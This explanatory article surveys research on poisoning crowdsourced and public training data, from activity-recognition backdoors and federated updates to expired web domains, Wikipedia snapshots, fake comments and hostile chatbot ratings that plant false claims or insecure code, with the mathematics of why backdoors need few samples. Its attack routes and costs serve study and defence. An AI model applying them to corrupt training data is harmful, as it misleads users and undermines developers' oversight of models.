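# Poisoning of crowdsourced and public training data, and whether local personalisation limits the damage

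## What is a shared training corpus, and what does it mean to poison it?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training samples to change what a machine-learning model learns. It threatens any model whose makers do not control where their samples come from. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that this lack of control is odd by the standards of ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls, passwords and encryption to keep outsiders out. People who build datasets often collect text and images from anonymous web pages or ask volunteers to send samples.

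A shared corpus is data pooled from volunteers, crowd workers or public sources. A developer trains one model on it, called the shared model, and sends every user the same copy. In some systems, each user's device then trains its copy further on that user's own data. This stage is called personalisation, or local retraining, and it produces a personal model. If a stranger has poisoned the shared corpus, personalisation might remove the damage or leave it in place.

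### Fitting a model to samples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. In supervised learning each training sample pairs an input $x_i$ (some sensor readings, say) with a label $y_i$ (the activity the person was doing). A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer for $x_i$ lies from $y_i$, and training looks for the parameters $w$ that make the average loss over all $n$ samples small:

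$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

For a neural network, the search usually starts from small random numbers. The training program runs samples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats these steps, often thousands of times. The formula has no term for whether a label is true, so false samples change the parameters by the same rule as genuine ones.

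### A shared model, retrained at home

Servia-Rodríguez, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training*, proposed the two-step arrangement so that a company would not have to collect everybody's raw sensor data in the cloud. Training a separate model for each user on only that user's data would also avoid this, but each user would have to label many samples by hand. In their scheme, a server first trains a shared model on public data or on data from a fairly small group of volunteers. Every device downloads this model and can use it at once. As the phone gathers new readings, the model predicts the activity, the user confirms or corrects the prediction, and the device retrains the model on these labelled samples. Retraining starts from the shared model's parameters instead of random numbers, so the personal model inherits what the shared model learned from its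 corpus, including any faults.

They tested this on WISDM, a public dataset of 35 people who carried an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed stairs, went down stairs, sat and stood. Each trace summarises ten seconds of accelerometer readings in 43 statistics. The dataset had 5,418 traces, about 150 per person. The network was small, with 43 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 units and six outputs, one per activity. It had 6,406 parameters, including bias terms.

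The researchers held out one person at a time and trained a shared model on the other 34. They then compared it, on the held-out person's traces, with a personal model and with a local model trained only on that person's data. With only a few local samples, the personal model did slightly worse than the shared one. From about 20 samples on, it did better, and it kept improving as more arrived. The purely local model took longer to become useful and overtook the personal model only at about 163 samples. The 163-sample figure is much less reliable than the 20-sample one, because only one person in the dataset had that many samples to train on.

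Retraining on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, took tens of seconds, so an ordinary phone could presumably do it too. The group also tried the scheme on sorting documents by topic, where a shared model built from Wikipedia articles cut the training rounds needed to reach a set quality by about 38% on average.

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues claim that malicious volunteers can corrupt the shared model with fake samples, but that an attacker must get into a user's device to corrupt local retraining. They argue this in a single paragraph and report no poisoning experiment, so both claims need evidence from elsewhere. They also do not discuss what local retraining does to a shared model that is already corrupt, and their accuracy results cannot show this because the experiments used no fake samples.

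### What a poisoner may want

The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first known case of poisoning to 2006, in an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goal, and there is an example of each goal in activity recognition.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who joins a project that collects sensor data from the public's phones and submits walking data labelled "standing". With enough such samples, the trained model confuses activities for everybody. Changing the labels but not the sensor readings is called label flipping, and it takes almost no skill.

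A targeted error is narrower. Suppose the system calls an ambulance when it detects a sudden fall. Shahid and colleagues imagine an attacker who trains it to classify a heart-attack victim's fall as sitting down. The system still recognises walking, jogging and stair use as well as before, so nobody has a reason to look for a fault.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an insurer might give a discount for exercise. A customer could then add samples to the shared corpus that record a sitting person giving the phone three sharp taps but are labelled "jogging". A model that learns this association works normally until somebody taps the phone three times. NIST notes that a backdoor, unlike other poisoning, requires control over both the training data and the input at the moment of use. The insurance customer has both, since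 the phone is in their own pocket. The backdoor is less useful against a stranger's phone, unless the trigger is a movement the stranger is likely to make anyway.

*CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) demonstrates in the laboratory that synthetic data can be used to plant backdoors in motion-sensor models. Real sensor recordings are scarce, so developers sometimes add artificial ones from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible data and can be guided by a text description. The researchers gave the diffusion model false descriptions, such as "An old man is running" for a recording of walking, and used the altered readings it produced as the trigger. With a tenth of the samples backdoored, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. The researchers describe the loss of ordinary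 performance as slight, and it was on recordings of car-factory workers, where the F1 score, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.986 to 0.961. On a dataset of everyday activities, it fell from 0.933 to 0.873, which a careful developer would probably notice.

Targeted errors and backdoors both leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged, and security researchers class them as attacks on a system's integrity. They class untargeted poisoning as an attack on its availability, because it makes the model useless for its job. The difference matters for personalisation. Users who retrain on ordinary samples give the model direct evidence about ordinary inputs, where untargeted poisoning does its harm, but they will almost never supply a correctly labelled sample containing a backdoor's trigger.

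### Measuring an attack

The size of an attack can be given as a *poison rate* or a *poison count*. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defending against backdoors, defines poison rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by all training samples, clean and poisoned together. Poison count is the number of poisoned samples. In a corpus the size of WISDM, a poison rate of 5% means altering 271 of the 5,418 honest traces or adding 285 fake ones. An average participant contributed about 150 traces, so two dishonest volunteers would be enough. In a corpus ten times larger, the same 285 fakes make a poison rate of about half a percent, and experiments would have to show whether they do less harm there.

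*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary test inputs that contain no trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. To compute it, a tester adds the trigger to inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class and measures the share that the model assigns to that class. The tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the class because even an unpoisoned model would assign them there, and they would be counted as successes.

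In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared label flipping and a backdoor on the same data, and the comparison shows why one measure is not enough. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. For label flipping at a 5% rate, they gave 400 images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they stamped a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner of the chosen images and relabelled them as zeros.

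| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 5% label flipping | Clean accuracy, 5% backdoor | Attack success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |

Someone tracking clean accuracy would have had a fair chance of noticing the flipped labels in the first two classifiers, but almost no chance of noticing the backdoor. The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, was less affected by the wrong labels than the others were, yet the trigger worked on it every time, so robustness to general damage did not indicate robustness against a planted behaviour.

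The figures come from small greyscale images, a plainly visible trigger and classifiers far simpler than a modern neural network, so they illustrate the measures but are weak evidence of how hard an attack is in practice. Label flipping can also do much more damage than it did here. In the activity-recognition tests by Shahid and colleagues, 5% flipped labels reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 94% to 77%.

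### When the data stays on the device

Volunteers in the scheme of Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues hand over their samples. Federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, builds a shared model without collecting the samples. In each round of training, a server sends the current parameters to a random selection of devices, called clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns its updated parameters. The server averages them, weighting client $k$ by its share of the samples, $n_k/n$, and the next round starts from that average. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on Android phones, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri.

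People walk and type differently, so their data differ and one averaged model suits nobody perfectly. Personalised federated learning is meant to fix this. In the simplest version, each client retrains the final model on its own data after the joint training ends, which is also the last step of the two-step scheme. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) studied this version in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. They found that as local training went on, accuracy on the client's own data rose or held steady, but accuracy on other clients' data fell.

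Other versions change the joint training itself. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) describes two. In FedPer, clients share the network's early layers and keep the later ones private, which is called partial model sharing. In Ditto, each client trains its own complete model alongside the shared one, with a penalty for differing too much from it.

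Federated learning also lets an attacker tamper with model updates. In data poisoning, the attacker controls training samples, and the training program runs as designed. In model poisoning, as NIST uses the term, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. A federated client can do either because it holds its own data and computes the update it sends to the server.

The second option is more powerful. Suppose a client carries a hundredth of the total weight, the current parameters are $w$, and the attacker wants them to be $w^*$. If the client trains honestly on false samples, its update moves the average by only a hundredth of the update's size. But the client can skip the training and send $w + 100(w^* - w)$. If the other clients' updates are small, the average lands close to $w^*$ in one round. A server can look for unusually large updates, but Goldblum and colleagues note that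 secure aggregation, which masks individual updates to protect privacy, also stops the server from screening them.

The boundary between the two attacks depends on where the computing happens, which is changing. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google now uses to train models for its Android keyboard. Phones no longer compute updates but upload encrypted training samples to servers, which train the models inside sealed hardware environments. These environments run only published programs and hide the samples even from the operator. A dishonest phone therefore has no update to inflate, but it can still send false samples. Since no person at the company can read the samples, any screening has to happen inside the sealed environment.

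## How do fake samples get into crowdsourced and public data?

An attacker can usually poison a shared corpus without breaking into anything, because the people who compile it deliberately accept samples from strangers. The routes into a corpus differ in who can add or change a sample, who checks it, and how much money or effort an attempt takes. They also suit different aims, because lowering a model's general accuracy usually takes a noticeable share of the corpus, while a few well-chosen samples can be enough to plant a backdoor or cause a single targeted error.

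### Volunteers and crowd workers

In a project that collects sensor readings from the public's phones, anyone who installs the app can add data to the dataset. Volunteers also label their own readings, and hardly anyone could tell from ten seconds of accelerometer data whether someone was climbing stairs or walking.

Photographs and sentences are easier to judge, so organisers often give the same item to several workers and keep the majority's label. This protects against careless workers or a single dishonest one, but only if every account belongs to a different person. Someone with three accounts can outvote two honest workers. Security researchers call this use of multiple accounts a Sybil attack. Opening the accounts is easy where an email address is enough and harder where organisers ask for payment details or proof of identity. Extra accounts also help an attacker where nobody votes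 on labels. The two dishonest volunteers who could poison 5% of a corpus like WISDM might be one person with two accounts.

### Malware labels

Some crowdsourced labels come from software, and an outsider can fool the software. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in training Android malware detectors in *Trust Under Siege*. Developers of these detectors need thousands of apps labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Many use VirusTotal, a website where people submit files and more than 70 commercial antivirus programs scan them. VirusTotal stores each file with the results, and dataset builders count an app as malware if enough programs flag it. There are far too many files to check the labels by hand.

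Antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are byte patterns or fingerprints of known malicious files. The researchers put a tiny file with a known signature into a harmless app, in a place where it did nothing. The antivirus programs correctly recognised the file, so they labelled the app "malware" even though it was harmless. The detectors studied do not read the part of the app that held the file, so they are trained on an ordinary app with the wrong label. The researchers call this label spoofing, and it has the same effect as label flipping without the attacker editing any labels.

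The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Antivirus programs flagged all 160, and an average of 13 out of 62 programs flagged each one. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no program flagged any of them. They then had VirusTotal delete the 160 fakes and simulated the rest of the attack on a private dataset of about 40,000 apps.

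The untargeted attack did modest harm when the researchers spoofed 1% of the training apps. With each detector set to a 0.1% false alarm rate, a neural network caught 43% of malware instead of 55%, and the other four detectors lost less than four percentage points each. A targeted attack needed far fewer fake samples. The researchers added five slightly different versions of TikTok, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At a 1% false alarm rate, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine TikTok in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At a 0.1% rate, two of the five detectors never flagged it.

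Lan and colleagues created the TikTok variants only as lists of features, not as working apps, so this half of the attack is less well proven than the uploads. Rebuilding an app also breaks its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies can use the signature to recognise altered copies of well-known apps.

### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, because storing the pictures themselves would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a list has to download the pictures, sometimes years after it was made, and gets whatever the owner of each address is serving that day. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

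In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains for $60 a year to control at least 0.01% (roughly 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. The attacker can choose the images but not the captions, which stay in the published list, so they have to look for captions that suit their purpose.

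Poisoning 0.01% of the dataset would hardly affect a model's general accuracy, but it is far more than an attacker needs to cause a targeted error. When the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset, the model trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

They also checked whether people still download these old lists. They bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched LAION-400M and a smaller dataset, CC3M, for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none.

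The researchers proposed protecting datasets with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If a dataset's maker publishes a hash for every picture, the downloading program can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. The makers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular downloading program gained an option to check hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had none.

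Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A developer who insisted on exact matches would lose about 60% of the pictures still available, which is a strong reason to leave hash checking switched off.

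### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its volunteer editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But language-model developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia's operator publishes twice a month. If the snapshot program copies an article while it contains a false edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site soon afterwards. The program runs on a public schedule and copies articles in a regular order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page.

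Carlini and colleagues compared the precision of such estimates with the time editors had taken to undo earlier bad edits, and concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in the English edition. They made no edits themselves, and they point out that editing limits and bans would probably stop anyone from reaching that share. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot, about one in fifteen. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and in the most vulnerable edition an attacker could poison 25.3% of the articles.

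Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikipedia's operator acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

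### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites show readers' comments below an article, and a crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, copies both. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text one operator with automated commenting software could get into a training corpus this way. To avoid spamming real sites, they inserted fake comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open language-model corpora.

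They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the fake comments. Filters for format, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that contained them. An attempt to plant a fake comment on a randomly chosen page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the corpus.

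Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, an open corpus. Reaching 0.13% would require an attacker to comment on every page that allows it, which nobody could do unnoticed. However, other researchers have planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. By the formula, placing that many would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 posts if the attacker skipped pages without comments. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out moderators and protection against automated posting that does not show in a page's code.

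The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route. An attacker can pay to place text on thousands of sites, but most advertisements load separately after the page opens, so their content is missing from the plain text that developers extract.

### User ratings

Companies that run chatbots often let users rate answers as good or bad, then use the ratings in later training. Every user can therefore add to the training data, but only by asking questions and rating the answers the model writes.

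Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. They asked a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and gave a good rating whenever it produced the false one. Training on those ratings made the model more likely to produce the false statement, including in conversations where nobody had asked for a random choice.

The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. The false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. When the model had to choose between two statements, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The effect was much weaker when the researchers simply asked what a wag is, with the model giving the false answer only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of 10,000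 ratings were hostile. Getting it to write insecure code was easier, and 60% of the model's programs contained the planted flaw after the attacker had supplied 200 ratings. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

These are targeted errors rather than backdoors, because an ordinary question on the subject triggers them. One user would struggle to supply a tenth of the ratings in a large commercial service. The researchers partly answer this objection with a test that mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack. They did not test commercial systems, whose operators may screen ratings or limit how many one account can contribute.

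In the scheme of Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, users also correct the model's predictions, but the corrections stay on the device. If a company collected them to improve the shared model, fake corrections could get into its training data in the same way.

### Open campaigns to spoil scraped data

Some people poison public data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, offers website owners a stream of faulty text and code to serve to AI companies' crawlers. Website owners can take part by adding a few lines of configuration. The project's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An unnamed member told a reporter that the people behind it work for major American AI companies.

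*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what the service produces and where it ends up. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses and had three people check a sample of 322. About two thirds of the sample contained a real defect, such as a program that did the opposite of what it should or a sports report about a team that does not exist. The checkers found no defect in the rest.

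Much less of it seems to have reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's web address. The researchers found one other website that ran the service, but Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies also run private crawlers and do not publish what they collect, so 14 is the minimum number in circulation.

Neither the organisers nor Zhang and colleagues have shown that Poison Fountain made any trained model worse. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor is poor evidence that Poison Fountain could make a model worse, because those documents all teach the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ in almost every document and are meant to cause general damage.

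Other campaigners point to successes that do not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that got a search engine's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. Companies do not retrain and release their models that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly looked up the page when somebody asked, and would stop repeating the story if the page were removed.

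### What screening catches and misses

Developers who build a corpus from the web filter out most of what they collect, including duplicates, pages in the wrong language, lists of keywords and text that looks badly written. This stops crude poison, but the filters mainly check a document's form. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's faulty code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those filters normally process code from such sites, not from web pages, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code there first.

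Even nonsense text can get through filtering. Crawler tarpits are programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In the study, only 16.4% of the tarpits' text survived filtering, but a trivial change to the punctuation raised that to 91.9%.

In the comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, the filters also rejected pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. Pages with fake comments passed 5.5% of the time and the same pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed the signal from attacks that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

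Checking whether a document is true would be a better test, but it is hard to automate. The three people who examined Poison Fountain's output agreed almost perfectly on which samples were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions, and the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Content can also be harmful even when no single document looks harmful. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

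Another approach is to look for samples whose labels disagree with those of similar samples. Lan and colleagues tested such a filter against 100 fake versions of TikTok. The fakes resembled one another and all carried the same false label, so each made the others look normal. With 1% false alarms allowed, all five detectors still flagged the real TikTok at least 90% of the time. At the stricter setting, a version of the filter that compared each app with its 11 nearest neighbours stopped the attack on three detectors, but their malware detection rates fell from 87% to 69%, from 56% to 9% and from 63% to 13%.

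A developer who keeps a set of trusted test samples can also check for untargeted poisoning by measuring the finished model's clean accuracy, and will notice a large drop however the fakes got in. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, so knowing where each sample came from is more useful against that kind of attack. Graf and colleagues recommend filtering comments separately from the article above them and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. A developer can do both without knowing what the attacker wants the model to learn.

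## How do fake samples change what a model learns?

Fake samples change a model's parameters by the same rule as genuine ones, so their effect lasts only if the genuine samples do not reverse it. In untargeted poisoning, the genuine samples counteract the fakes at every training step, so the outcome depends on the share of the corpus that is fake. In a backdoor attack, the genuine samples hardly affect the parameters that respond to the trigger, so a small number of fakes can be enough to implant the backdoor.

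### General damage

Suppose clean samples come from a distribution $P$, fake ones come from a distribution $Q$, and the poison rate is $e$. The training data then follow the mixture $(1-e)P + eQ$. If $L_P(w)$ is the average loss on clean samples and $L_Q(w)$ the average loss on fakes, training minimises

$$L_e(w) = (1-e)\,L_P(w) + e\,L_Q(w)$$

Let $w_0$ be the parameters that training would reach on clean data alone. The clean loss is at its minimum there, so its gradient (its slope in each direction) is zero. The fakes' loss usually still has a gradient at $w_0$, which we can call $g$. Training on the mixture ends where the two gradients cancel. Close to $w_0$, the gradient of the clean loss grows in proportion to the distance moved, at a rate given by its curvature $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. To first order, then, $H(w_e - w_0) + e\,g = 0$, and so

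$$w_e - w_0 \approx -e\,H^{-1}g$$

The parameters move in proportion to the poison rate. The loss on clean data rises more slowly at first, because $w_0$ is the bottom of a valley and the ground near the bottom is almost flat:

$$L_P(w_e) - L_P(w_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(w_e-w_0)^{\top}H\,(w_e-w_0) = \frac{e^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that estimates the average of some measurements by minimising squared error. Its best estimate is the mean of the training data. If the clean mean is 0 and an attacker makes 1% of the training data fakes with a value of 10, the estimate becomes $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. The average squared error on clean measurements rises by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If 2% of the data is fake, the estimate shifts by 0.2 and the error rises by 0.04. An attacker who cannot add more fakes can give them more extreme values. Setting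 1% of the data to 100 would shift the estimate by 1, but a simple range check would catch those fakes.

In these formulas, the number of fakes matters only as a share of the corpus. A hundred fakes in a corpus of 10,000 give a poison rate of 1%. In a corpus of a million, the same hundred fakes would cause a shift 100 times smaller and an extra loss 10,000 times smaller.

The need for the gradients to cancel also limits which parameters an attacker can reach. If fake values can be no greater than 10, they must make up at least 10% of the data to hold the estimate at 1, because a smaller share cannot balance the clean samples. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, develops a general method for calculating the smallest amount of poisoned data needed to move a given model to chosen parameters. Lu also found that neural networks withstand untargeted attacks much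 better than linear models do. This doesn't make them safe, as the damage from flipped labels in the tests by Shahid and colleagues showed.

### What pretraining runs show

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the poison rate when language models are trained from scratch. They trained models of five sizes on web text, from 135 million parameters with 8.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.29 billion parameters with 39.9 billion tokens. Each poisoned sequence was a short chat in which the user's message contained one rare character ten times in a row, and the reply was either random characters or a French translation of an English text. They mixed these chats with the clean documents so that the chats made up a chosen share of the tokens. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the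 same size, token budget and training schedule, testing both on clean text that neither had been trained on.

They report the relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

For small changes, $\Delta$ is almost equal to the rise in loss, so the derivation above predicts that $\Delta$ grows with $e^2$. The runs fitted a power law, $\Delta \approx C e^a$, but the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training budget, both $a$ and $C$ were higher for larger models.

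The exponent determines how much removing some of the poison reduces the damage. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth divides the damage by 100 if $a$ is 2, by 10 if $a$ is 1, and by about 3 if $a$ is 0.5. Partial cleaning would therefore have helped the smaller models much less than the squared law suggests.

Halder and colleagues prove that smooth problems cannot generically produce a fractional exponent. By "smooth" they mean that the losses have a power series around the clean minimum and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction there. The damage is then also a power series in $e$, with only whole powers. The gradient at the minimum is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and leaves the squared term. If training stops before it reaches the minimum, the first-order term remains, and its exponent is also a whole number.

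They propose heavy-tailed data as the cause, meaning data in which extreme values are rare but still carry a good part of the information. Consider again the estimate of a mean, and suppose the chance of a value above $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$. A learner can protect itself from extreme fakes by clipping every value at a threshold $\tau$, but this also removes genuine information and shifts the clean mean by an amount proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. Fakes placed at the threshold shift it by about $e\tau$. A higher threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, and the best compromise is a $\tau$ proportional to $e^{-1/q}$. The squared error then grows as

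$$(e\tau)^2 \propto e^{\,2-2/q}$$

For $q = 3$ the exponent is 4/3, so cutting the poison rate tenfold reduces the damage about 22-fold. As the tails get thinner, $q$ grows and the exponent returns to 2.

This calculation assumes plenty of samples for every parameter. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent changes to $q/(q+2)$ when each parameter depends on only a few samples. A single fake can then outweigh the genuine samples for the same parameter. The poison rate determines how many parameters are distorted this way, and each one adds about $\tau^2$ to the damage whatever the rate, so the total grows with $e\tau^2$ instead of $(e\tau)^2$. For $q = 3$ the exponent is 0.6, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage only fourfold. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

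The theory's connection to real language models is much less secure, because the pretraining runs used no clipping. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping after a limited time has a similar effect, because training has not yet settled the parameters in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For this to give a fractional exponent, the flat directions must follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers checked on one model of about 168 million parameters. They also assume that the runs lasted about as long as the effects of clean and poisoned data take to balance. They present the theory as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that several of its assumptions are untested. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and expect the exponent to change at very low rates, so the fitted curves are a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents.

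Exponents between 1 and 2 could also arise because the sum of a term in $e$ and a term in $e^2$ looks much like a fractional power over a limited range of poison rates. But two positive terms could not produce the exponents below 1 seen in the smaller models.

The type of poison also affects the damage. Every poisoned chat contained the same rare character, so a model could learn to produce gibberish only after that character, with little change to its ordinary predictions. False facts or flipped labels carry no such marker and might do more general damage at the same poison rate.

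### A weight that clean samples never move

The squared law requires the clean loss to curve in every direction. A backdoor exploits a direction in which it is flat. Take the insurance customer whose fake traces combine a sitting person, three sharp taps on the phone and the label "jogging". Suppose a linear model computes a jogging score

$$s = w \cdot x + v\,t$$

where $x$ holds the ordinary features of the trace and $t$ is 1 if the trace contains the three taps and 0 if it does not. The model answers "jogging" when $s$ is above one half. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for traces labelled "jogging" and 0 for the rest, the gradient for the trigger weight $v$ is

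$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (s-y)\,t$$

A clean trace has $t = 0$, so this gradient is zero however wrong the model's answer is, and only the fakes change $v$. On a fake trace, the ordinary features describe sitting and give a score near 0, but the label is 1. Training raises $v$ to close the gap $r = y - w \cdot x$, which is about 1. The fakes also push $w$ towards classifying all sitting as "jogging". The many clean sitting traces push $w$ back, but nothing pushes $v$ back. A high $v$ does not affect clean accuracy, because $v\,t$ is zero on every clean trace.

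The required number of fakes follows from the training procedure. Suppose the program goes through the corpus once in batches of $B$ samples, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of each adjustment. If $w$ has already settled, each fake moves $v$ by $(\eta/B)(r-v)$, and after $k$ fakes

$$v = r\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^{k}\right]$$

With $\eta/B = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, 69 fakes bring $v$ past one half, after which the model labels sitting as jogging when the trace contains three taps. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, because the extra training steps in a larger corpus don't change $v$. The number of fakes should therefore matter more for a backdoor than their share of the corpus, which fits the finding that about 250 documents can plant one in language models of very different sizes. Retraining this linear model later on a user's traces without taps also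 leaves $v$ unchanged, because the gradient is zero, although a neural network may behave differently.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single fake can be enough if it is extreme. When clean data never vary in the direction of the trigger (a pixel that is always black, for example), the best linear model splits into a benign part and a malicious part. On clean inputs, its predictions are identical to those of an unpoisoned model. More generally, they show that the fake plants the backdoor in a linear classifier with high probability if its size exceeds

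$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $R$ is the largest size of a clean sample, $C$ is the weight on fitting the data relative to keeping the parameters small, and $\tau$ now measures how much clean samples overlap with the trigger's direction. With no overlap, the expression becomes $1/\sqrt{C}$ and no longer depends on $n$. With some overlap, the required size grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so more clean data makes this attack harder.

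The proof also extends to neural networks under stricter conditions, and the attack succeeded every time on standard datasets of images, emails and other records. The paper does not examine whether a filter for unusual samples would stop the attack. Such a filter probably would work on motion data, since a spike far beyond what a phone's sensor can record is easy to reject.

### Where the argument for the count is loose

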